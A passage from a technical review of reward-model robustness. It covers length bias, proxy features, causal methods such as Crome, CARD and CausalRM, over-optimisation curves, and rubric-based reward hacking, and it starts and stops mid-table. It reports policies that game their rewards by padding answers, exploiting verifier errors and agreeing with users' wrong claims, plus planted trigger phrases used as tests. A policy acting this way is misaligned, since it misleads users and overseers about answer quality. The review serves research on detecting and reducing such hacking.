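| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
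| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. The average on RewardBench rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.6%, but random guessing would score about 50%.

The policy results are harder to explain. The policy trained with reinforcement learning against the retrained reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained against the original reward model. The raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and answers shrank from 2,048 characters to 1,118. A reward model at chance on benchmark pairs may still penalise rambling that a small policy often produces. The improvement is therefore evidence that shorter answers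 were better for this policy, but only weak evidence that the reward model recognises good content. For many prompts, it is also disputed whether shorter answers should count as better.

### Who defines quality

Crome's edits make the reward model sensitive to quality as Gemini identifies it, and Gemini can be wrong. The chosen answer on global warming includes the claim that clearing forests makes the land reflect less sunlight. Cleared land usually reflects more, and deforestation warms the climate mainly by releasing carbon. Crome has no step that corrects the chosen answer, so the error remains in the winning answer of all five degradation pairs. In the accuracy pair, the losing answer replaces this claim with one that the land becomes smoother, so the label trains the reward model to prefer one wrong explanation to another.

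Srivastava and colleagues asked whether Crome merely copies its teacher, the language model that writes its training edits. On RewardBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when used directly as a judge, and the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. With Gemma-3-27B in Gemini's place, the scores were 83.0% and 85.2%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as proof that Crome does not simply copy its teacher's preferences. The results do rule out plain copying, but a reward model can be more accurate than its teacher on average and still share the teacher's mistakes. A better test would use prompts on which Gemini and careful experts disagree.

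They also compared the attributes that Gemini and Gemma listed for 50 prompts. On average the two lists shared about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes, so more than a quarter of the attributes depended on which model listed them. The two models may still share a bias where they agree. The choice of attributes does matter, since accuracy on RewardBench fell significantly when Srivastava and colleagues instead edited five fixed style features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice).

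### Features nobody named

Both RRM and Crome are meant to protect against proxies that nobody listed. The argument is that labelling two answers as a tie when they are paired with an unrelated prompt trains the reward model to ignore every incidental difference between them.

Liu and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial proxy, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then training an ordinary reward model and RRM. They then added the same phrase at random to sampled answers. Best-of-n picked answers with the phrase less often when it used RRM than when it used the ordinary model. RRM had no information about the phrase, so this is direct evidence for the claim, though a fixed opening phrase is among the easiest context-free artifacts to detect.

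The main evidence for Crome comes from reWordBench, since its training included none of the benchmark's 23 changes. It beat RRM on 21 of them, by 9.1 points on average. Four changes account for nearly three-quarters of the net gain: three kinds of jailbreak text placed before harmful requests, and a swap of answer formats in arithmetic. The median gain was 5.6 points. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on one change, which appends the wrong code snippet after the right one and vice versa.

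The neutral pairs contributed less to Crome's resistance to rewording than the argument for them implies. Crome beat RRM on reWordBench by 9.2 points when trained without them and by 8.1 points when trained with them. They did help on hard chat questions, where Crome was seven points behind RRM without them and slightly ahead with them. So the resistance to rewording seems to come mostly from learning what quality looks like, while the tie labels seem to matter more where style is misleading.

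Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, prove a theorem about recovering the true reward in an idealised case. Every attribute is either present or absent, the true reward is a simple formula in the quality attributes, and each edit flips one attribute. Subtracting the two scores in a pair leaves only the flipped attribute's contribution and its interactions with the others, which a sparse regression can separate given enough varied pairs. The number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so going from a thousand such features to a million roughly doubles it.

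The theorem also assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious feature. Length violates this assumption, because making an answer more informative usually makes it longer. The published version of the paper keeps only a remark about the size of the error and lists a formal guarantee of invariance to spurious features as future work.

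## Separating quality from proxies inside the model

Training on edited pairs changes the data, and the network has to learn from it what to ignore. A developer can instead change the network so that it keeps quality in one part of its internal representation and proxies in another, and computes the score from the quality part alone. The representation is the list of numbers the network produces from a prompt and an answer before its last layer turns them into a score. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a padded version of each answer. But comparisons alone don't determine the relative weight of facts and words, so every such split relies on an extra assumption about which part is which.

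### A separate output for length

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives length its own output in the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as two linear outputs on one shared network, one for quality and one for length. The developer optimises the policy using only the quality output, so the policy should gain nothing from credit assigned to the length output.

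This works only if the network divides the reward correctly between the two outputs. In the earlier example, where every fact takes 50 words, if the outputs add up to the reward that fits the comparisons, the comparisons determine the sum but not how it is split. Something else in the training therefore has to keep the reward for length out of the quality output. ODIN also deals only with length, so a developer worried about tone would need a way to measure tone and a new output for it.

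### Penalising scores whose distribution changes with length

Wang and colleagues use a penalty that works for any proxy the developer can measure. It enforces statistical independence between the score and the proxy, a condition that Veitch and colleagues derived from counterfactual invariance. To handle length, they sort answers into length bands and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bands.

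They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Pick a function, average it over the scores in one band, average it over the scores in another, and square the difference. The MMD is the largest value this can reach for any function in a chosen family. The family usually comes from a kernel, a formula for how similar two scores are, such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). The largest value then works out as

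average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from one band, and y and y′ from the other. If every short answer scores 0 and every long answer scores 1, the result is 2 − 2 × exp(−1/2), or 0.79. If every short answer scores 0 while half the long ones score −1 and half score 1, the two averages are equal but the MMD is still 0.35. A penalty on the correlation between score and length would miss that difference.

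The training loss is the usual comparison loss plus λ times the sum of the MMDs over all pairs of bands. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and rejected answers.

For length this is the wrong condition, because informativeness makes answers longer. Suppose the number of facts and the amount of padding vary independently, with normal distributions and the same variance when padding is counted in units of 50 words. A reward of one point per fact ignores padding completely, but its correlation with length is 0.71, so the penalty opposes it. A score that satisfies the penalty is

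facts − words/100.

Under this score, adding a fact in 50 words raises the score by half a point, and adding 50 words of padding lowers it by half a point. A policy optimised against it would gain by cutting every word that doesn't carry a fact, including words that make an answer easier to follow. The conditional version does less damage because it lets chosen answers score higher than rejected ones as a group, but among the chosen answers the longer ones probably still have more facts.

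### Recovering quality with a measured stand-in

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when a network could recover the quality part exactly. They assume that text is an invertible function of hidden features, so the text determines the features. S is a measured stand-in for the proxy, such as word count or the presence of a certain phrase. The hidden features that vary with S are the proxy features, and those independent of S are the quality features, which may influence the proxy features.

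Their Theorem 1 also assumes that S has enough influence. Consider any set of feature combinations, such as "at least three facts and over 300 words". If membership of the set depends on the proxy features, the probability of being in the set must differ between at least two values of S.

1. Fit a model with this structure until it reproduces the joint distribution of text and S. Its learned quality part is independent of S by construction.
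2. For any set of values of the learned quality part, the feature combinations that produce those values therefore have the same total probability at every value of S.
3. If the learned quality part depended on a proxy feature, some such collection of combinations would depend on it too, and its probability would change with S. That contradicts step 2.
4. So the learned part depends only on the true quality features. Since the overall mapping is invertible, it loses none of them.

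The learned part is then an invertible function of the true quality features. It may mix informativeness with clarity, but a reward model can still learn any function of the two.

CARD first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the text from them. A penalty discourages dependence between S and the numbers that represent quality. A small network then learns the reward from the quality numbers alone. On synthetic data with known hidden features, regressions between the true and learned quality features explained 83% of the variance on average.

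They also ran two tests on text. The first, on sycophancy, used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and to the rejected answer in 20% of those where the user was wrong. In the second, a model judged whether shoe reviews were positive or negative, after training on positive reviews about colour and negative reviews about size. At test time, they varied how often the planted cue appeared with the right answer. The table gives the lowest accuracy across these rates.

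| Reward model | Planted agreement phrase | Planted review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Ng and colleagues used the best-performing weight for the MMD penalty, so the choice of weight didn't put it at a disadvantage. CARD's 63% is still not far above guessing, but it stayed within five points of a reward model trained without the phrase, so the small encoder (BERT, from 2018) may have limited both.

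The sycophancy result also falls outside the theorem. Preferred answers contain the phrase more often than rejected ones, so correctness varies with S in the training data. Correctness is then a proxy feature by the paper's definition, and a perfect implementation would discard it.

### Recovering quality from disagreement between raters

Theorem 2 in the same paper drops the stand-in and uses several raters. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features, plus noise. One rater might care about facts, clarity and length, and another about facts, clarity and bullet points. The theorem recovers the features that all the raters share, here facts and clarity, again up to an invertible recoding. It assumes that:

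- the distribution of a rater's rewards determines the weighted sum behind it;
- the hidden features vary enough that no fixed linear relation ties them together;
- the raters' weightings vary just as freely, which takes at least as many raters as there are features;
- a rater's weights never cancel exactly on the features that the rater uses.

Under these assumptions, any model that predicts every rater's rewards perfectly must have learned an invertible linear mixture of the true features. Sparsity narrows down the mixture, because if a learned feature combined length with facts, some raters' rewards would take more features to express than with the true features. The proof therefore limits the learned model to the true number of features per rater and the true number of shared features, both of which a developer would have to guess.

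The shared features are the quality features only if every rater cares about every aspect of quality and no proxy appeals to every rater. Ng and colleagues point out that a proxy that every rater rewards is indistinguishable from quality. The method is therefore poorly suited to removing length, confident tone and agreement, because the evidence on labels suggests that raters widely favour them. One rater who is immune to confident tone would be enough to remove it from the shared set, but one rater who never checks facts would also remove accuracy. The paper tests only the version with a stand-in, so no experiment supports this one yet.

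### Environments that change only the proxies

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a method called CausalRM, and proves a theorem about environments, meaning settings in which the data have different distributions. Its Theorem H.2 starts from an invertible mixture of reward-relevant and spurious factors. Environments alter only the spurious factors, and the reward depends on the relevant factors by the same rule everywhere. Once the relevant factors are known, the spurious ones have no bearing on the reward. The theorem adds three conditions:

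- Variability: a set of factor combinations that depends on the spurious factors has a different probability in at least two environments.
- Invariance: the learned quality part has the same distribution in every environment.
- Minimal sufficiency: the true relevant factors contain everything useful for predicting the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned part also contains everything useful.

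The first half of the proof uses the argument by contradiction from Theorem 1, with environments in place of S, to show that the learned part is a function of the relevant factors alone. If that function gave two different values of these factors the same code, the learned part would be a shorter summary that still predicted the reward. Minimal sufficiency rules that out, so the function is invertible.

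CausalRM, which trains without environments, compresses the representation into 128 numbers for quality and 512 for everything else. It computes the score from the 128 and trains a decoder to rebuild the original representation from both parts. A small adversary learns to predict the raters' choices from the 512 numbers, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. A KL penalty on each part limits how much information that part can carry.

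This training does not make the quality part have the same distribution across environments, so the theorem's invariance condition is an assumption about how training turns out. The adversary may even push proxies into the quality part. If longer answers win more often, length helps the adversary predict the choices, so training pushes length out of the discarded part. The decoder still needs that information, which encourages the quality part to hold it.

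The experiments are better than one would expect from this argument. The paper compares CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, both of which were given a measure of the proxy. The maths columns give accuracy at picking correct solutions over incorrect ones. For the phrase columns, "Sure, here is the response:" preceded 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and 30% of both in the test data.

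| Reward model | Maths, familiar tests | Maths, new tests | Planted phrase, familiar tests | Planted phrase, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On familiar tests, the phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points compared with clean training, and CausalRM's by 1.7. The theorem doesn't explain CausalRM's smaller drop. When exactly one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen answer about 94% of the time, so a quality part that held everything useful for predicting the labels would include the phrase. Experiments that removed one component at a time don't settle the cause either. Accuracy on the familiar phrase tests fell by 3.3 points without the adversary, 0.5 without the information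 limit on the quality part, and 6.7 without the limit on the discarded part.

In the paper's length test, which grouped correct maths solutions by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average normalised scores was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Because all the solutions were correct, informativeness confounds this comparison less than it would in open-ended chat.

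The paper also edited maths solutions by replacing only the final answer, which turned 100 correct solutions into wrong ones and 100 wrong solutions into correct ones on each of seven datasets. GoalRM and InfoRM are rival methods that learn representations without separating out the proxies.

| Reward model | Score fell when a right answer became wrong | Score rose when a wrong answer became right |
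|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

This is good evidence that CausalRM responds to the final answer, but it doesn't show that CausalRM ignores proxies, because these edits didn't change length or style.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning showed smaller differences. On the familiar maths tests, the starting model got 66.9% of final answers right, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model 67.8%, the GoalRM policy 72.5% and the CausalRM policy 74.0%. In dialogue comparisons between the CausalRM policy and the ordinary one, the judge Qwen3-Max preferred the CausalRM policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary one 12.1%, and the rest were ties. Two other judges gave similar results.

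### Removing one direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues don't retrain anything. They edit the representation inside reward models that already exist: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from AllenAI, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. To find the direction for length, they average the representations of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to a vector p of length one. For a new answer with representation h, they compute

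h − (p·h) p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. If the last layer is linear with weights w, this lowers the score by (p·h) × (w·p). An answer with p·h = 3 loses 1.2 points if w·p = 0.4. If w·p is negative, the reward model was penalising the feature and the score goes up.

**Length.** For each school maths problem, they compared an incorrect answer (about 184 words) with a correct one (about 171 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (about 477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often. DeBERTa favoured the padded version. Several of the newer models penalised it, probably because their developers had overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data. Removing the direction narrowed the gaps without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

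The same edit had mixed effects on the more varied prompts in RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07, but the Llama-based Skywork model's rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The Skywork model penalised padding in maths while giving longer answers higher scores in general, and removing the penalty raised the scores of long answers everywhere.

**Hedging.** Some answers began with the added phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. After the edit, the reward models preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong and unhedged answers on questions they got right.

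**Position in a list.** All five favoured answers in certain positions among multiple-choice options. The edit reduced this for three of them.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five reward models, was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their margin was five points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. They also tested the length edit by choosing the best of 64 answers to general prompts, using a new direction built from similar data instead of the one from maths. The edit cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five models. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias in this way can redirect optimisation towards another.

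The edit did little to reduce the model's reward for agreeing with the user. To test this, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, then added a right or a wrong suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
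| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The rate of agreement should be 0% when the user is wrong (first column) and 100% when the user is right (second column). Removing a direction for agreement could not lower the first column without lowering the second or causing other losses, because both columns measure the same behaviour.

They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They argue that a single direction can't remove this bias, because style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

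### Whether length, tone and flattery meet the assumptions

**The representation contains the quality features.** Both theorems with a quality part and a proxy part assume an invertible mixture, so the text or its representation has to determine the quality features. For flattery, it must determine whether the user's claim is true. The reward models could pick out the right answer to the questions in the table above, so they probably had much of this information. They still rewarded agreement with wrong suggestions, which suggests that having the information is not enough.

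Theorem 1 assumes that quality is independent of the proxy. Informativeness isn't independent of word count, so even a perfect application of the theorem would class it as a proxy. At best, the theorem would keep something like a score of facts minus words/100. The assumption also fails for tone when a model sounds more confident on questions it gets right, and for agreement because users are often right. A developer could create independence by padding a random half of the answers, but that means going back to edited answers.

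**The stand-in or environment changes the proxies in enough ways.** If the proxy features vary continuously, the condition that Ng and colleagues set can't hold with only two values of S, although they say two are enough. Suppose S records whether a terse or a wordy model wrote the answer, and lengths are normally distributed with the same spread, around 150 words for one and 250 for the other. The distance from 200 words then has the same distribution in both groups. A quality part that included a little of this distance would pass every test of independence from S but would reward padding in any answer over 200 words. With any finite number of groups, some event that depends only on the proxies is equally probable in all of them. Theorem 1 therefore needs a stand-in with infinitely many values. Word count comes close, but a yes-or-no label for hedging or agreement does not. Theorem H.2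 has the same difficulty with a finite number of environments.

**Environments change only the proxies.** Summaries and stories differ in length, but also in what makes them good. In an environment of medical questions, answers might be more confident because experts wrote them, but they would then also be more accurate. Separating flattery from quality would require two groups of users who invite agreement to different degrees but are wrong equally often. Developers could construct such environments, but they can't assume that existing datasets differ only in their proxies.

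CausalRM's standard for a perfect split is that the proxies have no effect on reward once quality is known. If raters like confident answers, a confident tone affects their labels, so a perfect split would keep tone in the quality part.

The assumption also fails for the true reward if a feature is partly informative. Readers may want a short answer to a simple question even if a longer one contains the same facts. An answer's tone should match its chance of being right, and Fein and colleagues found direct evidence that tone carries information about this. They attached a confidence label (low, medium or high) to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred label predicted whether the model was right. For the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, removing half of each direction raised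 it from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered it to 0.10. The right amount to remove differed between reward models, and the researchers needed the correct answers to find it.

Agreement is the hardest case. Redefining the proxy as agreement with false claims would satisfy the assumption, but the network would have to distinguish false claims from true ones before it could discard only the agreement with false ones.

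## Optimising a policy and reading the over-optimisation curve

Researchers usually test a repaired reward model under optimisation by plotting the gold reward during optimisation and looking for the point where it stops rising. These plots come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with a fixed gold model, and later papers still fit its formulas to their own results.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

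Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations. They optimised these policies either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the main runs. The gold model labelled the pairs without random error, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. These labels give only an order, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards afterwards. They also shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

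Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The average gold reward R is

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

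Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the height as α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

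| Draws | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1.16 |

With these constants, sixteen draws give nearly four-fifths of the possible gain in gold reward. Gold reward peaks at about 1,400 draws, is only 7% below the peak at 60,000, and would not return to zero until about 200 billion. A developer who stops at n = 64 would see no sign of over-optimisation.

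With the same constants, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at d = 54.6, or about 3,000 nats, so α and β from one method can't be used for the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold reward of 1.36 and returns to zero at about 55 nats. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at 7.4 times.

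Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward and to pass the peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a policy can drift in ways that increase divergence without changing either score. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

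Several other results bear on how to use such a curve:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so they withstood more optimisation.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
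- A KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Its effect was like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Inferring causes from α and β

Gao and colleagues suggest interpreting α and β in terms of the four Goodhart effects. The learned reward rises roughly in proportion to d, while the gold reward initially rises with slope α. They take the difference between the two slopes as the regressional loss, the part of each gain in learned reward that comes from error in the score. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, where the policy's answers have moved outside the range of the training comparisons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating.

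β shrinks in larger reward models, which fits this interpretation because a larger network may well extrapolate better. The interpretation of α is less secure because it assumes the learned reward is linear in d. Gao and colleagues report that a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly and that they found no satisfactory formula for them.

Even if the interpretation is right, it doesn't separate quality from proxies. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart, in their sense of the term, to behave like the regressional kind in their experiments. An example shows why. Suppose two reward models each score an answer as its quality plus something else:

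- Reward model A adds random error, because it learned from too few comparisons.
- Reward model B adds a bonus for padding, which is unrelated to quality.

If quality, the error and the bonus are normally distributed across the reference policy's answers with equal variance, and the gold reward measures quality alone, then half of each gain in learned reward is a gain in quality under either reward model (the next section derives this fraction). A and B give the same gold reward under best-of-n at every n, and at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The remedies differ, though, because more comparisons would reduce A's error but wouldn't remove B's bonus if the raters themselves like padding.

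A fall in the gold reward is no easier to interpret. The gold reward might fall under A because the network's errors grow on unfamiliar answers, or under B because the padding gets so long that it annoys readers. Either would appear as a positive β. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In an online discussion of their paper, one person conceded that some regressional loss separates cleanly but called the rest "a bit blurry".

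*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared best-of-n curves under two gold models. It takes a curve with almost no fall as a sign that regressional effects dominate, and a clear fall as a sign of more complex effects. This is reasonable, but reward model B also gives a curve with no fall, so the absence of a fall doesn't show that a reward model ignores padding. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, besides the familiar rise and fall, the true reward can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

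### The gold model's own preferences

The gold model in this experiment learned from human preferences between answers, so it may also reward proxies. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence that calls a pothole "a structural vulnerability", which scored 0.55, so by the gold model's standard the extra optimisation improved the answer.

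If the learned and gold rewards share a bias towards length, the gold reward will keep rising while the policy pads its answers, and the curve will make optimisation look safer than it is. Some shared bias seems likely, because all the reward models came from the GPT-3 family, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. Gao and colleagues list correlation between their reward models as one reason why the results might not transfer to real settings.

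The design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao, posting as leogao, writes that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right objective. For example, if the raters behind the gold model liked flattery, a policy that learns to flatter will earn more gold reward and appear to improve.

### Correcting for length when there is no separate reward model

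Suppose length were the main cause of the fall. Correcting for it should then move the peak or remove it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried this on methods such as DPO. These methods rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward for an answer is

KL weight × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

apart from a constant for each prompt. They then put this expression into the comparison loss, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues compared three versions of the loss: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts on 92,000 pairs at seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold reward they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

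Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model did worst, and the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no fall. Many runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The fits therefore give no reason to prefer either formula or to attach much meaning to the fitted constants.

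Rafailov and colleagues then added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected policy had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than the ordinary policy at low KL divergence, and its win rate still rose and then fell. They write that the correction may even have made over-optimisation worse, and conclude that policies can exploit features other than length. They are probably right, though the GPT-4 judge's own length preference makes the comparison less clear.

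They also measured how much of the policy's implied reward an answer's length alone could predict. Length predicted more of it in smaller models and when the policy had stayed close to the reference. Length may therefore matter most early in the optimisation, and something else may cause much of the later decline. If so, correcting for length would have little effect on the peak.

Their own explanation is that the loss does not constrain answers outside the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, and the dataset might contain one rater who prefers the first to the second and another who prefers the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third answer, as long as it gives the other two equally often. This is the identifiability problem described earlier,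 applied to policies instead of rewards.

### Two gaps between the training reward and quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between labels and intent that Gao and colleagues' design leaves out. Their reward came from a rubric written for each prompt, which lists weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong because the verifier credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters.

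Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Because only the grader differs, the gap between training reward and panel reward comes from the verifier.

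With the weak verifier, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, every 25 training steps, the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

| Verifier used in training | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
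|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise does not by itself show that the policy got better at provoking verifier errors, because once a policy stops improving, most of the remaining new credits will be errors anyway. An outside test does support the conclusion that quality fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores give 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

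Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in rejected credits under the weak verifier, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies don't over-optimise much more than smaller ones.

Most of the verifiers' mistakes were of three kinds, in similar proportions: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, crediting what the answer only implied, and crediting something merely related to the requirement. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the mix was nearly the same. Both sometimes credit a policy for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim, though the strong one does so less often.

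The panel may overstate how much incorrect credit remains under the strong verifier. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80 on a 100-point scale, against 79 to 81). Some of the credits that the panel rejected were therefore probably correct. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit only partly guards against this.

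The gap between rubric and quality appeared when panel judges compared the policy trained with the strong verifier on medical prompts with its starting model. Using the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but when they rated overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse than the starting model.

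| Quality rated | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for errors or other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The obvious way to earn such a reward is to add relevant-sounding material, and each extra claim could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence for this is correlational, and they trained only one run of each kind.

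Whether the trained policy got worse depends on the standard used to judge it. The judges who rated answers without a rubric had instructions to score conciseness as one of five qualities and to rate a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. By the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, the same training run improved the policy a lot, though those rubrics also put most of their weight on what an answer should contain. A developer who counts padding as a fault will accept the judges' overall ratings. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because almost everyone counts accuracy as part of quality.

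### Measurements that would show what changed

The most useful addition to the curve is the gold reward at a fixed length. Singhal and colleagues did something similar for the learned reward by grouping answers into 20-token bands. Doing this for the gold reward would distinguish runs that look identical on an ordinary plot. Suppose that 80% of the reference policy's answers are short, with an average gold reward of 1.0, and 20% are long, with an average of 1.5, so the overall average is 1.1. Three optimised policies all reach an overall average of 1.4.

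| Policy | Share of long answers | Gold reward, short | Gold reward, long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
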